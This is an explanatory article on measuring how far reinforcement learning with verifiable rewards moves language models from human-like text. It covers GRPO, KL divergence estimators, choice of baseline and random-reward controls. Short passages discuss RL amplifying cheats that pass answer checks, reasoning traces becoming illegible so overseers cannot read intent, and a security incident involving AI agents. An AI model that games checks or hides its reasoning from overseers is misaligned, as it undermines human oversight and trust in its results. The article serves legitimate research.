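# Measuring how far reinforcement learning moves language models from human-like behaviour

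## Imitation, reinforcement learning and what drift means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, so that it continues a passage roughly as a human writer might. Later training changes how the model uses that ability. Since the end of 2024, much of this later training has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The procedure does this whether or not the attempt resembles anything a person would write. Researchers disagree about how far the resulting models have moved from their human-like starting point, partly because they use "drift" for several different changes.

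### Fitting a model to human text

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Given the start of a passage, such as "The capital of France is", it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token the writer used. If that token is "Paris", a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.22. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and repeats this process trillions of times. Pretraining is imitation in the sense that the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often writers continued their sentences with each token.

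Pretraining alone produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example of how one behaves. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base wrote George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. The continuation is a fair guess at what a web page might contain, though it is a poor answer.

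Pretraining approximates the human distribution, or the probabilities with which people would write each possible text in a given context. Nobody can observe this distribution. Web text is a sample from it, but leaves out most of the reasoning people do in their heads. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define drift as distance from the human distribution, but they treat that distribution as an unknown fixed point and do not try to compute it. Measuring drift therefore requires a substitute for the human distribution, and the base model is the obvious candidate.

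Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same method as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns the format of answering a question and then stopping. OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million, and Lambert says most were synthetic, some of them generated by GPT-4o. SFT is still imitation, but the model is often imitating another model's version of a helpful person, so it may have moved some way from the human distribution before reinforcement learning starts.

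### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers instead of example answers. The model samples several answers to each of many questions, a program checks them, and the training step makes the passing answers more probable. This cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions.

RLVR checks answers with simple code. For "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", the code extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For a request to write a Fibonacci function, it runs the function and tests, among other things, that the tenth value is 55. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that is still common, takes its reward from a second network that predicts which answers people would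 prefer. RLVR doesn't need that network because the answer is either right or wrong.

Two features of RLVR matter for drift. The model generates its own training text, so there is no human passage for it to match. The checker also evaluates only the final answer, not the reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before it, which may run to thousands of tokens. SFT on worked solutions penalises every token of the trace that strays from the example, but plain RLVR, as Sullivan and Koller stress, places no constraint on the trace. Some developers add small rewards for using a fixed format or staying in one language.

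### One update with four answers

The most widely copied algorithm for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in its role of choosing what to write. Suppose the policy gives four answers to the prime-number question: 77, 75, 77 and 58. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

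advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. (Software that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead.) Every token receives its answer's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the two wrong ones. A clumsy phrase in a correct answer is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem, because the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

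A clip keeps each update small. The algorithm divides a token's new probability by its probability under the policy that sampled the group, and raising this ratio past an upper limit, usually 1.2, does not improve the objective any further. A token at 1 per cent can therefore rise to about 1.2 per cent in one round. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper limit to 1.28 because the tighter one restricted how much rare tokens could gain. The clip compares the policy with a recent version of itself, not with the original model, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes the sampling policy from the frozen starting model for this reason. A token that gained the full 20 per cent in every round would go from 1 per cent to over 50 per cent in 22 rounds.

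The group arithmetic also shows that RLVR has trouble learning behaviours the model almost never produces. With one correct answer out of four, that answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. With four correct or four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. *DAPO* discards such groups, and many developers filter in advance, keeping only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A behaviour has to appear in a sample before training can reward it. At 16 samples per question, a solution that the model finds once in a hundred tries appears in about 15 per cent of groups, and one that it finds once in ten thousand tries appears in fewer than 0.2 per cent.

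This does not prove that RLVR can only strengthen behaviour the model already has, because success rates change during training and gains on one question carry over to others. A solution that was too rare to earn rewards at the start may become common enough to earn them after a few thousand updates on easier problems.

### The regularised objective

Developers who want to keep the model near its starting point can write that wish into the objective. The regularised form is:

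maximise E[reward] − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference)

E[reward] is the average reward over the trained model's own answers. The reference is a frozen copy of an earlier model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. This is the reverse KL because the trained model comes first. It is large when the trained model often produces answers that the reference would rarely produce.

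Suppose a question has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives the right one once in a thousand tries while the trained model gives it half the time. The reverse KL is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.76. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, which in the objective as written above would make the penalty for this change 0.11. Expected reward would rise by almost 0.5, so the objective would still favour the change. GRPO computes the penalty token by token, so its figures would differ.

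The objective also has a known exact solution, in which the probability of each response is its probability under the reference multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. When the reward depends only on correctness, all correct responses get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities are the same as in the reference. A model trained perfectly on this objective would be the reference with its wrong answers mostly filtered out. Real training runs do not reach that optimum, but it illustrates what reinforcement learning with no drift in style would look like.

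The choice of reference model determines what the penalty measures. *DeepSeekMath* describes the reference as usually the SFT model, so the penalty measures distance from that model rather than from the base model or from people. In the iterative version of its algorithm, the current policy also replaces the reference at the start of each round, so the penalty measures only the drift since that round began.

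Many recent recipes drop the KL term. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that setting β to zero is common practice, and Lambert lists Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero among the models trained without the term. One reason is that the penalty in RLHF guarded against a model exploiting flaws in a learned reward network, and a rule that compares two numbers has fewer flaws to exploit. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) says it drops the term to encourage exploration. *DAPO* gives the reason most relevant to drift, arguing that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can diverge a good deal from its initial state anyway. Some recipes still keep the penalty, such as the search-agent recipe of September 2026.

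Without the term, every policy that always answers correctly scores the same, however strange its traces. The model may still stay close to the base or SFT model, because training starts there and uses only text that the current model already produces. Sullivan and Koller also cite a hypothesis called RL's Razor, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to arrive at solutions close to the base model. But any closeness that remains is a by-product of the method, since the objective no longer rewards it.

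### Three things called drift

Sharpening moves probability towards behaviours that the base model already produces at a practical rate, without adding new ones. Sullivan and Koller found a clear case in a small Qwen base model on school mathematics problems. After answering, the model kept inventing and answering further questions, while the checker read only the last answer. The model scored 20 per cent, but its first answer was right in another 41 per cent of cases. RLVR raised the score to 79 per cent, and roughly two thirds of the gain came from the model learning to stop after its first answer.

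Language drift occurs when a model's wording, or what its words mean, moves away from human usage. This can make the model harder for people to follow even when what it does is unchanged. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", where a person would say that only owners can merge. Changes of meaning are harder to spot because each word still looks familiar.

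Drift can also mean that a model starts finding solutions that were practically out of its reach before. Similarly, a child who cannot ride a bicycle will not manage it by trying a hundred more times this afternoon, but can ride after some weeks of practice. In principle, the earlier model could have produced almost any solution with unlimited samples, because it gave almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

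These changes can occur separately. A model may adopt odd wording while solving the same problems as before, or solve new problems in textbook prose. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RLVR only sharpens base models, which already contain the trained models' reasoning paths. Liu and colleagues (2025), in their work on a prolonged training method called ProRL, argue that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the base model lacked.

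Even clear evidence that reinforcement learning discovers behaviour new to the model would not show that the model had moved away from human behaviour, since the child on the bicycle is doing what millions of people do. Departure from imitation should therefore be defined more strictly, as successful behaviour that the base model would practically never produce and that people do not produce either. Gibberish does not qualify because it does not succeed. Long division that a small model works out through trial and error does not qualify either, because people invented it, even if the method is new to the model. If the base model already occasionally produces a trick that no person uses, making that trick more frequent is still sharpening.

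### Why closeness to human text matters

Several arguments about language models assume that they stay close to human text. The most direct is that if a model writes out its thinking in ordinary language before it acts, an overseer can read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. This only works while the words mean the same thing to the model as to the reader, so language drift damages this kind of oversight even if the model solves no new problems. Sullivan and Koller warn that illegible reasoning traces make it harder to determine a model's intent and predict its actions. They cite recent security incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as grounds for concern.

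Other arguments concern behaviour. A model that imitates people should have roughly the same range of strategies and mistakes as people, so experience with people is some guide to what it will do. New reach weakens that inference, and a true departure from imitation would invalidate it for the behaviour in question. Sharpening mostly preserves the inference but can still make behaviour worse, because human text contains plenty of cheating and RLVR will make a cheat more common if it can pass the check. Someone who knows how students cheat would at least know where to look for such cheats, but that knowledge would be little help against a strategy that no person has ever tried.

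## Choosing the baseline and the controls

The amount of drift measured depends heavily on the baseline the trained model is compared with. This baseline can be the human distribution, a sample of people working on the same task, the base model, or the SFT checkpoint. Control runs matter too, because a model can change during RLVR for reasons unrelated to getting answers right. For example, some Qwen models improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards.

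### Four possible baselines

The human distribution is the baseline that the question is really about, but it can only define drift, not put a number on it.

People working on the same task are the closest observable baseline. A researcher can give 300 people the same problem and compare their wording, methods and mistakes with the model's, which gives direct evidence of whether a behaviour is human. But this produces texts without their probabilities, so a strategy missing from the sample may just be rare. If none of the 300 uses a certain trick, up to 1 per cent of people might still use it (at 95 per cent confidence). People also tidy up their solutions before handing them in, so a reasoning trace full of false starts looks much stranger next to a textbook proof than next to a recording of someone thinking aloud.

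A base model can assign a probability to any text and generate as many samples as the compute budget allows. Comparing it with the finished model measures the combined effect of all training after pretraining, including SFT. The comparison can show that a behaviour is new to the model, but it can't show that people don't already behave that way.

Using the SFT checkpoint as the baseline separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT, but it also hides any drift that SFT caused. If the SFT examples came from another model with an odd style, and RLVR doesn't change that style, the measured drift in style is zero.

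### Base models that are not a clean start

If the pretraining data contain model-written text, the base model is a poor proxy for human behaviour. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 1 of 10,000 solutions and chatbots use it in 1 of 100. If chatbots wrote a tenth of the solutions in the corpus, a base model that fits the corpus will use the phrase in about 11 of 10,000. An RLVR model that uses it in 1 of 100 then does so about 9 times as often as its base model but 100 times as often as people. A strategy that first appeared in an earlier RL-trained model may also enter the next model's pretraining data. If RL then makes that strategy more frequent, the change will look like ordinary sharpening.

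A researcher can sometimes see that a base model does not behave like a person, even without knowing who wrote the data. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers to a set of mathematics problems. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output and wrote that down too. It gave the distance between two points as 10.816653826391969, a level of precision very few people would attempt in their heads. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model saw many worked solutions of this kind in pretraining.

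To check a baseline's training data for model-written text, researchers can pretrain a model on a known corpus and search that corpus. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on a known corpus of 50 billion tokens in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. However, knowing the source of a text does not guarantee that a human wrote it. Researchers can instead use an old base model whose training data predate ChatGPT, but they would then be studying a weaker model.

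Sometimes the model called the "base" has already been trained beyond pretraining. ProRL, a prolonged RL training method, starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its RL-trained R1. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) treats this small model as the base when counting which problems ProRL gained and lost. The counts are valid for the ProRL stage, but they don't measure how far reinforcement learning as a whole has moved the model from pretraining, because any habit the small model learned from R1 is counted as part of the base. They can also overstate what is new, since a solution that is new to the small model may be common for R1.

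Clean pairs of base and RL models are scarce. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) accepted only RL models trained directly from a named public base model, with no SFT or distillation (training on another model's output) in between. This rule excluded 12 of the 22 candidate pairs.

### Prompts, seeds and the SFT control

A base model and its RL-trained successor should receive the same prompts and use the same decoding settings. Lowering the temperature, for instance, makes sampling favour probable tokens more strongly, so any model's answers become less varied. If the two models run at different temperatures, the comparison can show sharpening that training did not cause.

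The scoring program must also recognise correct answers in the format each model uses. In one of Lyu's examples, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B", while the RL model puts B inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. A program that reads only the box marks the base model's answer wrong. On 500 school science questions, the measured gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points when the program read only the box, and 9.8 points when it read both formats in the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, 82 per cent of the reported gain came from the change of format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain did, because that base model already used the box when asked.

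Identical prompts can still put the base model at a disadvantage. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, the markers that separate a user's question from the reply, substantially lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR only restored the performance the model had without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with an irrelevant prompt than with the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to have gained reasoning ability should at least beat the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. The safest practice is therefore to report two comparisons, one with identical prompts and one with the best prompt found for each model.

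An SFT run on the same questions helps to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more training on the subject. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset with SFT and, separately, with the RLVR recipe *DAPO*. On the Minerva benchmark, the *DAPO* model solved 40.8 per cent of problems in one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the *DAPO* model solved 55.2 per cent and the SFT model 66.9 per cent. Both runs used the same starting model and questions, so these cannot explain why the *DAPO* model solved fewer problems at 256 attempts. The SFT solutions might explain it, because they expose the model to outside text that RLVR does not provide. A tighter control would run SFT on the base model's own correct answers.

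It also helps to compare checkpoints with equal accuracy. Otherwise a highly accurate RLVR model may look further from the base than a mediocre SFT model simply because it has learned more. Sullivan and Koller use matched checkpoints in their work on language drift. Models with equal accuracy can still differ, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same RLVR training to two checkpoints of OLMo, an open model from Ai2, that had both scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic. The best run from one reached 8.5 per cent, and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent.

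Those results come from best runs, which can be very misleading. In another of their experiments, one of 16 runs took a checkpoint from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, but the average gain was 4.5 points across all 16 runs and about 0.4 points across the other 15. Researchers should repeat each run with several seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training) and report them all. Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked and note that some seeds failed to improve on their early checkpoints.

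### Training on random rewards

A control run with random rewards uses the same questions, algorithm and number of updates as the main run, but its rewards carry no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, the paper that made this control famous, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several reward rules. The model began at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding the untrained model's most frequent answer added 27.1, rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding any boxed answer added 13.8. Random rewards, given to each answer with a probability of one half regardless of its content, still added 21.4 points.

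Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under such rewards. The effect also shrank on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff. There, the correct reward clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python more often. Training sharpened this existing habit, raising it from 65 to over 90 per cent of answers. Forcing the untrained model to open with "Let's solve this using Python" alone raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

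It is harder to explain why random rewards would favour the habit. They push each token up as often as down, so the average push should be zero. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip. Once a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, the clip cancels further upward pushes but leaves downward ones. Below 0.8 times the old value, it does the opposite. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token at 85 per cent, whose upper limit would be 102 per cent. The token can never reach that limit, so the clip can only cancel downward pushes on it, which strengthens habits that are already strong.

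Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs the clip affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and switching it off often improved the results, whereas Shao's group had seen no reliable gain without it. Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. With 16 answers per question, *n* of them correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as *n*(16 − *n*)/16. The loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are, but it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so they need a further argument about which kind of mistaken reward dominates. Even with that argument, a smaller loss would not explain why strong models improve.

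Wu, Zhang and colleagues blame memorised test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation by locating middle layers in the network that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions.

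Memorisation probably explains a good part of the MATH-500 result, but it cannot explain all of it. Mao and colleagues also used synthetic arithmetic, training two OLMo checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage on selected, task-focused text. When the stored answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Answer quality cannot explain this difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same answers. In a further test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without that instruction, no run passed 23 per cent.

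*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. For measuring drift, having a random-reward control matters more than knowing the cause. If a random-reward run produces the same gain or change in style, a researcher cannot attribute it to the checking of answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues compared MATH-500 outputs from before and after training, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical texts. The score was 0.60 after random rewards and 0.56 after correct ones, so the wording changed almost as much when the reward carried no information. To tell how much of that change came from training, a researcher would also need the overlap between two samples from the model before training.

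### Access to the models

Most of these comparisons require more than the finished model. The table lists the main measures and what an outsider can do with a closed frontier model without the developer's help, as of October 2026.

| Measure | Access needed | Possible for outsiders on closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the base model | Samples from one model and token probabilities from both | No |
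| Token-level changes | Full token probabilities from both models at the same positions, in practice their weights | No |
| pass@k coverage | Samples and an answer checker | Yes for the released model; no for the change since the base model |
| Odd language in reasoning | Raw traces | Only in traces that the developer or an evaluator publishes |
| Solution strategies | Samples of answers, code or actions, and human solutions to compare | Yes, though hidden reasoning may conceal how the model got there |
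| SFT and random-reward controls | Weights of the starting model and the means to train it | No |

The main obstacle to measuring a closed model is that outsiders don't have its base model. Even where a commercial service returns probabilities for a few likely tokens, outsiders can't compare them with the base model's probabilities. Using another company's open base model would mix the effect of reinforcement learning with differences in pretraining data. Comparing successive releases of a closed model shows that the product changed, but not which stage of training changed it.

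The public mostly sees raw traces from closed models in fragments. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an illegible passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that became public through an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Such a fragment proves that this kind of language occurs, but estimating how often would require a random sample of traces, which only the developer can draw or let someone else draw.

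## Measuring divergence from the base model

The most common single measure of drift is the KL divergence between the trained model and its base model, which requires access to both. Researchers can measure it after training even if the developers trained the model without a KL penalty. Estimating it takes fairly little compute, but the result is easy to misread because it depends on which model comes first in the formula and grows with the length of the answers.

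### KL over whole answers

For one prompt, the reverse KL is:

KL(trained ‖ base) = Σ T(y) · ln(T(y) / B(y))

The sum runs over every possible answer y. T(y) is the probability that the trained model writes that answer, and B(y) is the probability that the base model does. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The KL is 1 nat if every answer the trained model writes is e (about 2.72) times as probable under that model as under the base model. It is zero only when both models give every answer the same probability.

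A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, including that of the token that ends it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Suppose the trained model gave the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.30, and the base model gave them 0.25, 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing each trained probability by the base probability and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.69, 0 and −0.69, which add up to zero. A single answer can have a negative total, but the average over all the trained model's answers cannot be negative.

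By the same arithmetic, the KL over whole answers exactly equals the sum, over positions, of the expected KL between the two models' next-token distributions. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses a form of this identity in which the expectation is over partial answers written by the first model. Reverse KL therefore compares the models' next-token distributions on partial answers that the base model might never have written.

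Researchers estimate the KL from samples because they can't sum over every possible answer. They draw several answers to each prompt from the trained model at temperature 1, because a lower temperature would sample from a different distribution. They run both models over those answers and record the probability each assigns to every token. For each answer, they sum the log ratios of the trained model's token probabilities to the base model's, then average these sums over answers and prompts. To estimate forward KL, they sample from the base model and invert the ratio.

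### Why direction matters

Suppose a base model uses three strategies for a type of problem, at rates of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001. The table compares it with two models that training might produce.

| | Base | Narrowed model | Model that took up the rare strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.30 |
| Strategy B | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Strategy C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.76 |
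| Forward KL from base (nats) | 0 | 2.08 | 0.69 |

The narrowed model has a small reverse KL because it nearly always uses the base model's most common strategy. Its forward KL is large because it almost never uses strategy B, which the base model used in two out of five answers. The other model uses strategy C in half its answers, 500 times as often as the base model. This contributes 0.5 · ln 500, or 3.11 nats, to its reverse KL, and the other two strategies contribute negative amounts. Its forward KL is small because it still uses A and B at about half their old rates.

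The two directions therefore rank the models in opposite orders. Reverse KL is better at detecting behaviour that has become much more common, and forward KL at detecting behaviour that has been lost. Neither proves that a behaviour is new. A thousand samples from this base model would more likely than not include strategy C, so even the 2.76 nats could come from sharpening behaviour the base model already had.

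### Estimators and their errors

Averaging the log ratio gives an unbiased estimate, which means that its errors cancel out over many repetitions. Individual estimates can be noisy, though, and can come out negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post, proposed this alternative:

r − 1 − ln r, where r = base probability / trained probability

Over samples from the trained model, r averages 1, so adding r − 1 to the log ratio leaves the average unchanged. The result is also never negative, because ln r is never greater than r − 1.

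Schulman tested both estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the curves were very close, with a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single log-ratio estimate was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for the alternative. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviations were 2 and 1.7 times the true value. He also tried half the squared log ratio, which has low variance but is biased. Its bias was 0.2 per cent at a true KL of 0.005 and 25 per cent at 0.5.

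The alternative thus loses most of its advantage as the distributions move apart, and with language models it can be much worse than the log ratio. Amini and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model with a version fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each prompt. With one review per prompt, the log ratio gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while r − 1 − ln r gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the low average to numerical instability and the large spread to reviews, often negative ones, for which r is enormous because the fine-tuned model rarely wrote them but they were quite likely under the original model.

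The narrowed model in the table has the same problem. It uses strategy B once in a thousand answers, but when it does, r is 399 and the alternative estimator returns 392. Those answers contribute 0.39 of the true 0.50 nats. About nine in ten samples of 100 answers will contain none of them, and for those samples the alternative estimator gives only about 0.11, while the log ratio gives about 0.51. The standard deviation per answer is 12.4 for the alternative and 0.21 for the log ratio. An estimator that works well for small changes can therefore understate the narrowing a researcher is trying to measure.

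If the full next-token distributions are available, the researcher can get a better estimate by computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled answer, instead of using only the token the model wrote. These values are then summed across positions. Amini and colleagues proved that the sum is unbiased and has no more variance than the plain log ratio. In their test, it gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11. The models compute these distributions anyway, so the method adds little computation.

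All these estimators require samples from the right model. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, r − 1 − ln r is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the first model. On other text it still gives a non-negative measure of difference, but it estimates neither forward nor reverse KL. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) report that during GRPO training with a KL penalty, the measured KL on answers stayed nearly flat while a similar measure on the text of the questions kept rising. The questions came from a fixed dataset, so the measure on questions is not a proper KL estimate, but it shows that the model's probabilities kept changing on text that the penalty did not cover.

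The size of the KL penalty used in training can't replace a measurement of the finished model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found, in a small model of binary sequences, that unbiased estimators of KL can give biased gradients when used in training. Among the versions it tested, only the log ratio placed in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. A developer who penalises KL may therefore be pushing the model in a somewhat different direction from the one that minimises it.

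### How much change the task requires

A KL of 3 nats means little without something to compare it with. One useful yardstick is the smallest KL that could produce the observed gain in accuracy. Let z be the base model's success rate on a problem and α the trained model's. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) splits the reverse KL exactly:

KL = α ln(α/z) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − z)) + α · KL among correct answers + (1 − α) · KL among wrong answers

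The first two terms measure the divergence that comes from the model succeeding more often. The last two measure how training changes the relative frequencies of different correct answers and of different wrong answers. These last two terms are zero if training changes only the balance between correct and wrong answers.

Raising success from 12 to 96 per cent requires a KL divergence of at least 0.96 ln(0.96/0.12) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.88), or 1.87 nats. If the measured KL is 6 nats, at most 4.13 nats are drift that the task did not require, and some of that drift may still have helped the model learn.

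A small excess does not prove that training only sharpened the model. If the base model succeeds once in a million tries, reaching 96 per cent requires a divergence of at least 13.1 nats. The excess over that minimum could be zero even though the trained model routinely does something the base model almost never did. Reporting the minimum as well as the excess is therefore useful, because a large minimum shows that success used to be rare.

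Researchers should also calculate the minimum divergence separately for each problem. Suppose a base model averages 12 per cent because it solves half the problems 23.9 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate to 96 per cent on both halves requires an average of at least 3.84 nats, about twice the figure calculated from the overall success rate. A researcher who used the overall rate would count almost 2 nats of required change as unnecessary drift.

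A second comparison is with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes which answers come out without changing the model. Its reverse KL from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Earlier papers had given this formula as the exact value. In the 2024 paper's counterexample, there are two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, whereas the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when no two outputs have the same reward and each is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to repeat one.

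Rewards in RLVR tie because every correct answer gets the same score. If the base model succeeds 12 per cent of the time, drawing 25 answers and keeping one that passes the check raises the success rate to 95.9 per cent. The formula gives an upper bound of 2.26 nats on the KL divergence from the base model, but the actual divergence is 1.87 nats. This is the minimum for that success rate, because the method does not favour any correct answer over another. Selecting among the base model's answers could therefore explain the whole gain with no KL beyond this minimum.

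The limit is useful mainly when a model exceeds it. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples produces a divergence of at most 5.9 nats from the base model, so a model at 8 nats has moved further than that selection would move it. A model at 4 nats is within the limit but may have moved in quite a different direction from best-of-n sampling.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue roughly that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the minimum KL. They attribute this to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current samples. If they are right, reinforcement learning's excess KL would be small even without a penalty.

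Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. The reinforcement-learning runs rewarded success and had no KL penalty. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs for the language models used the same prompts, with worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the unrelated scores barely changed as accuracy rose. With SFT, the models lost earlier abilities as accuracy rose, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

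To find out what predicted this forgetting, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. Given a handwritten digit, it had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the correct answers were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had previously learned to classify. Forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and reverse KL for 93 per cent. The total size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 per cent. When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, both training methods followed the same curve. In the language models, forward KL accounted for 71 per cent of the variation.

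On the chemistry task, GRPO and a simpler method that learned only from the model's own correct answers both stayed close to the starting model. Two methods that used fixed answers moved further, even though one of them also learned from wrong answers. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to stay close because it samples the current model rather than because it penalises mistakes. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the labels that gave perfect accuracy at the smallest KL. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning had not found the best possible solution.

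Later work supports the main comparison. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the reduced forgetting to on-policy data and rules out the KL penalty as the cause. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 80.5 per cent on a science benchmark before training, 80.2 after GRPO and 42.7 after SFT on answers from a larger Llama model. SFT on Qwen's own initial answers still reduced the score to 51.8 per cent, so imitating another model's style explains only part of the loss. Forgetting again rose with KL divergence from the starting model.

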